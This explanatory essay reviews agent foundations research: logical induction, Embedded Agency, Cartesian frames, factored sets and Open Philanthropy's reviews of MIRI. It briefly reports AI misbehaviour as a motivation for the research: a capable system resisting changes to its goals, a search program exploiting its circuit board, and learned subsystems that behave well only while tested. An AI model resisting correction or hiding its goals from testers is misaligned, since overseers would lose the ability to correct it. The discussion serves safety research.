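# Has agent foundations research made progress? Assessments of logical induction, embedded agency and the work that followed

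## What agent foundations research set out to do, and what would count as progress

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. Its researchers look for exact definitions and theorems, which they hope will help make advanced AI safe. Most of the work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The research draws on logic, probability theory, game theory and the philosophy of decision, and very little of it involves running an AI system. MIRI calls the core of the programme highly reliable agent design (HRAD), and much of the debate about the field uses that name.

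Until 2013 MIRI did research, trained people in rational thinking, and ran an annual conference. That year it kept only the research and turned most of it towards mathematics. MIRI (2013) gave largely practical reasons for this in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. Some open problems about safe AI were so confusing that nobody could yet state them precisely, and MIRI called these philosophy problems. Others were already precise enough to count as mathematics. Mathematicians could work on these without sharing MIRI's views about AI, good work on them was easier to pay for, and MIRI thought it had a head start.

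The deeper motive is an argument about design mistakes that Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out at length in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. A system more capable than its designers will meet situations they never tested, and it may find solutions they never imagined. Their example is a 2002 experiment in which a search program that had to design an oscillator turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. So good behaviour in tests is not enough, and developers also need to understand what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this system solves it. Without that understanding, they have to rely on intuition, and some of their choices will be wrong. Such mistakes are tolerable in ordinary software because developers can switch it off and fix it. But a very capable system with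 almost any goal would have a reason to resist being changed, so an early mistake might be impossible to repair.

Soares and Fallenstein compare the theory they want with the theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No machine can search the whole tree, but the idea of it lets programmers explain why a practical shortcut should work. Even if this is right about chess, a similar theory of general intelligence may not exist, or the people who build the first generally intelligent systems may be unable to use it.

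### Logical uncertainty

One of the gaps that MIRI wanted to fill concerned logical uncertainty, which a reasoner could remove by thinking, without learning anything new about the world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) used the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians then had a good deal of evidence for the hypothesis but no proof, so "very likely true" was a reasonable opinion, and they could improve on it by thinking more but not by observing the physical world. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with the AI model Claude, and two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The axioms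 of mathematics had therefore already settled the question in 2016, while mathematicians were still uncertain about it.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about logical consequences, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it believes, a property called logical omniscience. One law of probability is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and B be the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis follows from the axioms, then A implies B, and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 should have been equally certain of the hypothesis in 1859, when Riemann proposed it. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same argument with a distant digit of pi.

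An obvious patch is to apply the law only to implications that someone has already proved, but that leaves open the interesting question of what probability to assign before the proof. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, many people became somewhat more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly two. How much more confident should they have been? Garrabrant and colleagues call their method, logical induction, a "partial solution" to this problem. The problem matters for AI because, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, any agent that works out the consequences of a plan or the output of a program is reasoning under the same kind of uncertainty.

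### Embedded Agency as a map of the problems

Logical uncertainty is one of a larger set of problems laid out in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). They released a first version in 2018, partly as a hand-drawn comic, and substantially revised the text in August 2020. *Embedded Agency* opens with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her own choice is one more fact about it.

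The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI is already a good theoretical model of Alexei. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can generate, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so the agent is computationally more powerful than any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant want an equally clear model of Emmy, and they sort the obstacles into four areas: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. They warn that the four overlap a great deal.

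Decision theory studies how an agent can compare its options when it will take only one of them. The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent is a program that can reason about its own source code and the code of its world. It spends a long time searching for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x dollars, and if I take the ten I get y dollars". If it finds one where x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten. The agent receives whichever bill it takes. Given enough time to search, it always takes the five, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten.

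The problem comes from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the five.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the five and gets 5.
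3. The second half is true as well. The agent does not take the ten, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The system can prove this much about itself, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The $10 looks worthless only because the agent is not going to take it, and further thought does not correct the error.

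Switching from proofs to probabilities does not solve the problem either. To work out what would follow from taking the $10, an agent divides by the probability that it takes the $10, and if it is sure that it won't, it divides zero by zero. Giving that action a small probability makes the division possible, but the answer can still be wrong. For example, an agent that turns right only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits will conclude that turning right goes with being insane, and will keep left even if turning right is better. Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns from experience. But trying an action once may not show the results of adopting it as a policy. A security guard who steals once, at random, may get away with it, while an employer who can read the guard's character will not hire someone who steals as a matter of policy.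 People take the $10 without any trouble, so they must be doing something that the formal models leave out.

**Embedded world-models** concerns beliefs about a world too large for the agent to represent in full. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that its observations contradict. If the true world isn't on the list, many of the guarantees of Bayesian learning no longer hold, and the agent's probabilities may oscillate forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates this problem for AIXI. An environment that contains a second AIXI is not computable in the sense that AIXI requires, so the true world is missing from the first one's list. Work from 2015 on "reflective oracles" gives such agents a way to model one another, but only if they have unlimited computing power.

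**Robust delegation** is the problem of building a successor more intelligent than oneself and being right to trust it. The first agent cannot check what the successor would do in every case, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It needs a general argument instead. The natural one is that the successor reasons as the first agent does, and the first agent's reasoning is sound, so the successor's is too. In formal logic, a system that accepts this argument about itself becomes inconsistent, again because of Löb's theorem. Researchers say that a trait "tiles" if an agent that is free to modify itself or build a successor would keep it, and a good deal of later work has been a search for such traits.

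**Subsystem alignment** deals with problems that arise inside the agent. A wide enough search for a program that solves a problem may find one that has its own goals but behaves well while it is being tested. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a toy case in which a program should print 1 forever and a single 0 is a catastrophe. The longest possible wait before a first 0 grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so in the worst case no practical amount of observation is enough to justify trusting the program.

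### Does a stated problem count as progress?

Demski and Garrabrant accurately describe their text as an "informal survey of obstacles". It reports some partial answers and leaves nearly all of its problems open. They say they do not expect some future AI to fail because it is bad at the five-and-ten problem, but they see the puzzle as a symptom of wrong basic concepts. They liken their work to science and consider most other safety research closer to engineering.

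Whether a map of this kind is an achievement depends on which part of the work one thinks is hard. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) describes philosophical problems becoming mathematical ones and then engineering ones, and on that view, stating a problem precisely completes the first step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, went further in a remark collected in Rice's *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020), saying that much of the benefit lies in "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open". The precedents MIRI cited in 2013 include Kolmogorov on complexity, Shannon on information, and von Neumann and Morgenstern on rational choice. These are impressive, but in each case the work supplied a definition and theorems along with the question. They are therefore a better argument for counting the five-and-ten problem, which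 is exact, as an achievement than for counting a list of areas as one.

The sceptics in Rice's survey object for different reasons. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects theories of rationality to stay imprecise and thinks an imprecise theory can guide only what is built directly on it, whereas all of machine learning lies between these theories and an advanced AI. Another commenter likes the aim of becoming less confused but would look to cognitive science before mathematics and logic.

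### Three tests of progress

People in these disagreements judge the field by three tests, often without saying which one they mean: whether someone solved a stated problem, whether qualified outsiders found the work good, and whether anyone else could use it, above all on real AI systems. All three bear on tractability, or how much closer extra effort or money can be expected to bring a solution. Soares and Fallenstein used the word more modestly, for problems that are concrete and "admit immediate progress", and they conceded that it was less clear whether anyone could solve theirs completely.

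A solved problem is the firmest evidence of progress, because others can check a proof. It shows that researchers' existing methods can answer at least one question in the area. It is much weaker evidence about the neighbouring questions, which may be open because they are harder, and no evidence about whether the answer matters for safety. Researchers also have some freedom in deciding what counts as a solution. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that nobody knew what a satisfactory solution to logical uncertainty would look like, so researchers listed properties that a good reasoner should have. A theorem showing that those properties can be achieved is a real result, but how much of the original problem it solves depends on how good the list was.

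Outside judgement, which funders relied on in 2016 and 2017, is a check on that freedom. Experts with no stake in the programme can judge whether a result is new and deep, and whether the question was worth asking. But the right experts are hard to find, because the work falls between philosophy, mathematics and computer science. Rice and Manheim (2022) observe in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* that none of the disciplines it touches has fully evaluated it. Attention can also be mistaken for approval. MIRI reported with some pride that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft within hours of its posting, but this shows little more than that a well-defined problem can attract a first-rate mathematician. Even a favourable review is an opinion about work already done, and a reviewer may admire a theorem while expecting the next one to take decades.

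The test closest to the field's purpose is whether other people use its concepts. If people who did not invent a concept rely on it for their own purposes, it probably captures something beyond its inventors' taste, and if it helps them explain or repair a working AI system, it is hard to call the concept irrelevant. A lack of use is harder to interpret. Soares and Fallenstein expected the theory to come first and its application to wait for systems that did not yet exist, so they would have predicted a few years without applications, but a useless theory would have no applications either.

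How much a lack of use should count against the research also depends on the argument for doing it, and Rice and Manheim distinguish four. The most modest is that the work yields some useful understanding. Another is "deconfusion", the claim that people cannot make advanced AI safe while their basic concepts are muddled. A stronger version is that the research will produce a theory exact enough to build at least one safe agent from the ground up, and the most ambitious is that it will produce a theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent, including an opaque neural network. If nobody can apply the results to neural networks, that seriously weakens the last argument but only slightly weakens the case for building a safe agent by other means. In statements by MIRI's staff, Rice found deconfusion more often than the other three. It is also the hardest of the four to check by looking for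 uses, because a developer who thinks more clearly after reading a theorem may leave no trace of it in the code.

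## Evidence from the mathematics: what was proved

Logical induction is the field's strongest case for progress, if progress means solving a stated problem. Garrabrant and colleagues defined an exact standard for reasoning under logical uncertainty, gave an algorithm that meets it, and proved that many desirable properties follow from the standard alone. Later work on Cartesian frames dealt with where an agent ends and its environment begins, and work on finite factored sets dealt with which facts come before others.

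### A market in logical sentences

The standard comes from an analogy with a stock market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 60% has to buy and sell shares in it at 60 cents. The reasoner sets new prices every day, where a "day" is one step of the computation.

A program called the deductive process slowly releases theorems. In the standard example, by day n it has released every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner should give theorems a high price well before the program releases them.

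A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. Its running time may grow, but only polynomially with the number of the day.

Suppose that shares in a sentence and its negation cost 60 cents each. A trader who sells one of each takes in $1.20. Only one of the two sentences is true, so the trader will owe $1.00. The trader gains 20 cents without risk and without needing to know what the sentence means. If the prices stay like this forever, a trader who repeats the sale every day makes unlimited money.

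The general definition uses plausible worlds. A plausible world on a given day is any assignment of true or false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence released so far true. The trader's cash and shares have a value in each plausible world. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all plausible worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

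Under this definition a trader can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5, and once "A or B" has been proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

This idea has a long history in "Dutch book" arguments, which defend ordinary probability theory on the grounds that anyone who violates it will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Taken literally, these arguments set too strict a standard, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem the bettor doesn't can win for certain. Garrabrant and colleagues relax the standard by considering only efficient traders and allowing each to win a finite amount. That amount can be large. For example, the two prices could stay at 60 cents each for the first million days, costing the reasoner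 $200,000, and still meet the criterion if they improved afterwards.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The proof gives an algorithm that simulates all efficiently computable traders and sets prices that none of them can exploit.

One part of the logical induction algorithm, TradingFirm, combines traders into one large trader, adding one each day from a list of all efficient traders. A subroutine shrinks each trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than a fixed budget. Nobody knows in advance what budget a trader needs, so the firm runs a copy with every whole-number budget and gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). Together, the weighted copies can lose at most two dollars. So if any trader could make unlimited money, the firm could too.

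The other part, MarketMaker, has to find prices at which the firm makes almost nothing. Any set of prices can be adjusted by raising the price of every sentence the firm would buy and lowering the price of every sentence it would sell. As long as the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only sentences that already cost a dollar and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot gain in any world. MarketMaker searches by brute force for fractions close enough to these prices that the firm gains at most 1/2^n dollars on day n, which adds up to at most one dollar over all days. The firm therefore does not exploit the market, and so no efficient trader does.

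Requiring traders' orders to vary continuously with prices also lets the market price self-referential sentences. One such sentence states that its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy it whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would balance the orders. But a continuous trader has to shift gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the prices approach 50 cents.

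### What follows from the criterion

Most of the theorems are proved by showing that if the prices lacked a given property, some efficient trader could exploit them. For example, the price of every sentence converges, because if a price swung forever, a trader could make unlimited money by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, with a price of 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

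These two results are less impressive than they sound. Demski had published an algorithm with coherent limits in 2012, and it is easy to get theorems right eventually by giving every sentence a probability of 0 until a proof turns up. The important theorem shows that the inductor learns early. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems, one a day, then the probability the inductor gives the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however hard the theorems are to prove. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a particular input would prove that case, but might take longer than the age of the universe. From some day on, the inductor is still almost certain of the nth case by day n.

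Other theorems cover cases with no such pattern. If no efficient method can predict certain very distant digits of pi, the probability a logical inductor assigns to such a digit being a 7 approaches 10%. Logical inductors are also calibrated. Of the sentences they assign a probability of about 80%, about 80% are true in the long run, provided that the proportion converges. If it doesn't, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning to near 80%.

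Another theorem concerns an inductor's trust in its own future beliefs. Roughly, the inductor's current probability for a sentence, given that its later probability for that sentence will be above 95%, is at least about 95%. Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding trust in one's own proofs.

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind, and their algorithm has 12 of them. They designed it for only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten followed. That is a good answer to the worry that researchers might choose a list to suit their solution. One of the remaining five properties is that belief in a general law should approach certainty as confirming cases accumulate, which no computable reasoner can combine with coherence. The algorithm fails on two more, efficiency and the ability to concentrate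 on the questions that matter for a decision. It is unclear whether it has the last two.

### The dispute over guarantees that hold only in the limit

All these guarantees are about what happens eventually. Critics object that they therefore give no reason to trust the probabilities on any particular day, and that nobody can repair this by working out a timetable. Garrabrant and colleagues proved the second point themselves. Suppose that a computable function could give, for any sentence and any threshold below one dollar, a deadline after which the price stays above the threshold if the sentence is a theorem. Then anyone could find out whether a sentence is provable, by running two searches side by side:

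1. One search looks for a proof. If the sentence has one, this search finds it.
2. The other looks for a missed deadline. If the sentence has no proof, its price settles strictly below one dollar, so for some threshold it eventually misses the deadline.

Because one of the searches always ends, the function would give a general method for deciding what is provable. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no such method exists, so the function cannot exist for any logical inductor. Even the theorem about early learning applies only from some unknown day onward.

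Defenders reply that logical induction is an existence proof. Nobody had shown that a computable reasoner could have all these properties together, and much of learning theory begins with such results. Statistical learning theory, for instance, guarantees that the rule that best fits the data will do well on new data if the class of possible rules is not too rich. Finding the best fit for a neural network is computationally hard, so engineers use a shortcut that works for reasons nobody fully understands. Unlike logical induction, though, statistical learning theory states how much data is enough, so the comparison only partly supports the defenders. Bayesian inference is a closer parallel because it too may take arbitrarily long to find the truth if the truth started with a very low probability.

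Their better reply is that a trader's winnings have a known limit, even if the timing is unknown. The firm as a whole gains less than one dollar, and the other copies lose at most two, so the copy of trader k with budget b can never win more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Suppose a trader sells a sentence and its negation whenever their prices add up to more than a dollar, increasing to a full share of each when both cost 60 cents. It risks nothing, so a budget of one dollar is enough. If it is tenth on the list, it can win at most $6,144. It wins 20 cents on each day that both prices are 60 cents, so there can be at most 30,720 such days after it joins the firm, although they may come at any time.

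This guarantee resembles the limits on the number of mistakes common in online learning theory, but the dollar limit doubles with every place on the list. If the same trader were in hundredth place, the limit would be about 8 × 10^30 dollars, which is too large to be useful in practice.

In 2026 a supporter building on logical induction made a different complaint, that the criterion is too strong to approximate well. The binary digits of pi look random, and a sensible reasoner short of time would give each digit an even chance of being 1 until it had worked the digit out. But a program can compute the nth digit in polynomial time, so some trader can bet on it correctly, and the inductor's prices must eventually be right about the nth digit by day n. The same is true of every other pattern that an efficient program can find. The algorithm can't save time by leaving out unpromising traders,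 because a tiny fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited, and there is no obvious way to try every strategy with much less computation.

Garrabrant and colleagues never offered the algorithm for practical use, and they described its running time as "abysmal". The objections therefore do not affect the theorem, but they weaken the hope that the algorithm could be developed into one that people could run. Admitting only faster traders would make the inductor quicker but less capable, and it would still have to take all of them into account.

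Of the problems in *Embedded Agency*, logical induction helps most with embedded world-models. A trader can correct one flaw in the prices without a theory of the whole world, so the reasoner's hypotheses don't need to include the true world. The self-trust theorem is relevant to robust delegation, but it covers only trust in one's own later forecasts, not trust in the actions of a successor with a different design. Logical induction helps little with decision theory. In the five-and-ten problem, once the inductor is sure that the agent won't take the ten, nothing guarantees a sensible estimate of what taking it would bring. With an unlucky order of traders, an agent that relies on the algorithm can keep taking the five.

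### Cartesian frames

Cartesian frames, which Garrabrant introduced in 2020, describe the boundary between a reasoner and the world, whereas logical induction describes only the reasoner's beliefs. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each state of the environment, and the resulting world in each cell. For example, the columns might be rain and sun, and the rows "always carry an umbrella", "never carry one", "carry one only in rain" and "carry one only in sun".

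An agent controls a fact if one row of the table makes the fact true in every column and another row makes it false in every column. This agent controls whether it carries the umbrella. An agent observes a fact if, for any two rows, the table also has a row that matches the first wherever the fact is true and the second wherever it is false. This agent observes whether it rains, but it would not if the last two rows were removed.

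No agent can both control and observe the same fact. If it could, it would have a row that made the fact false whenever it was true and true whenever it was false, which is impossible. This is a small theorem, but it derives a familiar limit on agents from the table alone, without assuming separate channels for observation and action as AIXI does. The framework can be used to compare different ways of separating an agent from its environment, but it does not determine which table fits a given physical system or which row the agent should choose.

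### Finite factored sets

A Cartesian frame begins with a division of the world into two parts. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) begins instead with an undivided set of possible outcomes and considers every way to break it into variables. Any way of sorting the outcomes into groups counts as a variable. A factorisation is a list of variables, called factors, such that choosing one group from each factor fixes exactly one outcome.

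Three variables split the four outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 into two pairs: the first digit, the second digit, and whether the digits are equal. Any two of these variables form a factorisation. The only other factorisation has a single factor that separates all four outcomes.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. If the factors are the first digit and whether the two digits are equal, the first digit's history contains only itself and the second digit's history contains both factors, so the first digit comes before the second. If the factors are instead the two digits, each digit's history contains only itself, and neither comes before the other.

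Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. Garrabrant's main theorem is that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. It also covers independence given some further fact. The theorem means that statistics can be evidence about order in time.

Suppose that the first digit is 1 in 30% of cases, and that the second digit is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The two digits are correlated, but the first digit is independent of whether they are equal. If that independence reflects orthogonality, the first digit shares no factor with "equal or not". But the second digit and "equal or not" together determine the first digit, so the first digit's history must lie within their combined histories. It therefore lies entirely within the history of the second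 digit, which means that the first digit comes before the second.

Researchers usually draw such conclusions with the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which arrows connect variables chosen beforehand. If the two digits are the only variables, a correlation between them fits an arrow in either direction. The variable "equal or not" would settle the direction, but the digits completely determine that variable, and Pearl's basic method cannot infer an order among variables related in this way without experimental data. Garrabrant's method treats all variables alike, including those that are determined by others.

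The method assumes, as Pearl's does, that independence in the data is not a coincidence. If the first digit were a fair coin toss and the copy went wrong half the time, all three variables would be independent in pairs, and the same reasoning would lead to a contradiction. The number of factorisations also grows very fast, from 4 for a set of four outcomes to 1,681 for eight and more than 13 million for twelve. Garrabrant was surprised that the standard online encyclopedia of integer sequences had no entry for these numbers, and added one in 2021. Such a natural notion had apparently been overlooked, which is some evidence that the work was new but no evidence that it is useful.

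In *Factored Space Models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) restated the theory in terms of random variables and worked out its exact relation to causal graphs. They showed that causal graphs generally fail to represent independences exactly when some variables are functions of others. One example involves the energies of all the particles in a gas, their average, and the reading of a noisy thermometer that measures the average. Given the average, the individual energies carry no further information about the reading, and given all the energies, the average carries none. In a causal graph, these two independences would together imply that the reading is independent of both the energies and their average, which is false, so no graph has exactly the right independences.

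A factored space model does not have this problem, and its criterion for independence works for any variables, including functions of other variables. One can also turn any causal graph into such a model, and the standard theorem about independence in causal graphs then follows as a special case. This result is better evidence of progress than the new definitions alone, because it connects them to a theory statisticians already use.

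The factored-set work bears on two of the areas in *Embedded Agency*. An agent smaller than its world has to use coarse descriptions such as temperature alongside finer ones, and factored-set models represent both in one structure. Decision theory needs an account of which facts come after a choice, and a definition of time could supply part of it. Garrabrant left most applications to embedded agency to future work. None of these results directly helps with subsystem alignment. The theorems on factored sets cover only finite sets of outcomes and assume that the reasoner knows every logical relation among its variables, an assumption that logical induction removed.

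## Evidence from expert reviews and funding decisions

In 2016, while deciding how much money to give MIRI, Open Philanthropy (a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving) asked experts to judge the difficulty and relevance of MIRI's research. Nobody has published a fuller outside assessment of agent foundations research.

### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. The selection leaned towards work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Four results concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth concerned software that reasons about software like itself.

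Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each paper. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and its relevance to safe AI. Staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

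Logical induction was one of the five results, but no outside reviewer saw it because MIRI had not yet written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews. The 2016 verdict therefore mostly covers work that came before logical induction, the field's strongest theorem.

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Of the four advisors it consulted for that estimate, only Christiano had reviewed logical induction, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

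The advisors generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of how relevant the research was particularly tentative, and some advisors thought the research could be valuable if done well.

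*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did impress people. It uses proof-checking software to let a program check proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on to any chosen depth. The outside reviewer, whose report appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of the advisors also thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" for safety because they expected advanced AI to rely on heuristics and use logic only where it helped.

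### The two earlier papers on logical uncertainty

*Inductive Coherence*, which Garrabrant had written with three colleagues, was about assigning probabilities that respect the logical relations between claims. For example, if a reasoner knows that two claims cannot both be true, the probabilities it assigns them should add up to at most 1, even before it can tell whether either is true. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, was about learning from patterns when the answers to longer computations arrive later and later.

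One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* asked why anyone should care about the particular properties in its definition. The reviewer also noted that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, and suspected that no procedure could tell how close an estimate was to its final value. Logical induction resolves the first objection because its properties follow from a single criterion, but the objections about speed and convergence apply to it equally.

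One advisor objected instead that the paper was about perfect reasoning, when safety needs something else. The advisor argued that a system can miss some patterns and still be perfectly safe if it is suitably uncertain. But a system that meets the paper's standard may be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. This advisor preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate the reward its actions will bring.

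The reviews of *Asymptotic Convergence* were harsher. One outside reviewer thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other found gaps in the central proof that could probably be repaired, and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two. This reviewer also found it odd to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises from a shortage of it. An advisor added that the paper assumes away the hard part by supposing that some available forecaster is already as good as possible on long computations as well as short ones. Given that assumption, a learner can obviously rely on what it sees in the short ones.

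Several of these critics liked the topic better than the papers. The outside reviewer who found *Inductive Coherence* uninteresting was "quite enthusiastic about the general space", and the advisor who criticised *Asymptotic Convergence* thought it worthwhile for someone to explore logical uncertainty.

Soares was then MIRI's executive director and an author of both papers. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with nearly all of the "day or two" review and admitted that the proof had been lax, and Taylor posted clarifications. But Soares defended the paper against the suggestion that a standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records, would have done just as well. The paper describes a series of coin tosses in which each toss is counted many times before the next one, in runs that keep getting longer. By the end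 of a run, the standard method assigns a probability of nearly 1 to the coming tosses matching the latest one.

His main reply was that neither paper was compelling alone. MIRI found it interesting that the obvious way of respecting logical relations was incompatible with the obvious way of learning patterns, and attempts to combine the two led to logical induction. This was a fair point, and the theorem supported it within months, but a reviewer reading only one of the papers could hardly have seen it.

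### What the reviews could show

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's investigation, asked MIRI to predict them. Soares sent back percentages for each of the four written papers.

| Paper | Soares's forecast for outside reviewers (bad / middling / good) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% / 65% / 10% | Strong praise from the one outside reviewer |
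| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither outside reviewer much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | Two unfavourable reviews |
| *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed, counting advisors and outsiders together |

MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had no time for the long conversations needed to see why the results mattered. If that is right, a lukewarm review is only weak evidence against progress. Suppose a paper containing real progress has a 20% chance of a good review, Soares's figure for *Inductive Coherence*, and a paper containing none has a 5% chance. Someone who starts at 50% should still put the chance of real progress at about 46% after a lukewarm review, and at 80% after a good one.

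The 5% is only an illustration, and a group doing poor work would have as much reason to predict poor reviews. Some of the forecasts were also wrong. Soares gave the HOL paper a 10% chance of the reception it got, and he said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. So unenthusiastic reviews were not inevitable. The reviewers recognised good work in proof-checking software, a field with settled standards, and they could tell an easy proof from a hard one. MIRI barely disputed those judgments. The reviewers were much less able to judge whether a new definition would lead to useful research, so their lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence on that question.

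Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, mainly because it had reservations about the research. Its reasons for giving anything included doubt about its own assessment of the research and the chance that MIRI's work would improve. Other reasons were that MIRI had been early in explaining the danger of AI with the wrong goals, had brought other people into the field, and had spent a lot of staff time on the review. Because some of these reasons were unrelated to the research, the size of the grant is a poor measure of how highly Open Philanthropy rated the theorems.

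### One very positive review

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, sooner and on a larger scale than it had planned. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the grant provided $1.25 million a year, half of a conservative budget, on condition that MIRI raised the other half elsewhere.

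If good reviews of such work are rare, a single one should count for more than several lukewarm ones, as the arithmetic above suggests. This review was also the first known one of the finished theorem by an outside expert of this standing, so it filled the largest gap in the 2016 study. But Open Philanthropy had been looking for such an enthusiast, and finding one means less the more people are asked. The reviewer's interest in AI safety may also have made the review more favourable. The balance of its advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it was now more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That is a reason to fund the research even if it probably won't turn out to be so valuable.

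The grant also settled a bet. Gregory Lewis, a critic who thought MIRI had too few tangible results to show for its budget, had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably. The loser would pay a charity of the winner's choice. Lewis conceded, and Shulman sent the money to MIRI. The outcome shows that Open Philanthropy's assessment had improved, which at least one careful critic had not expected, but Shulman could have won even if the review had still been unfavourable overall.

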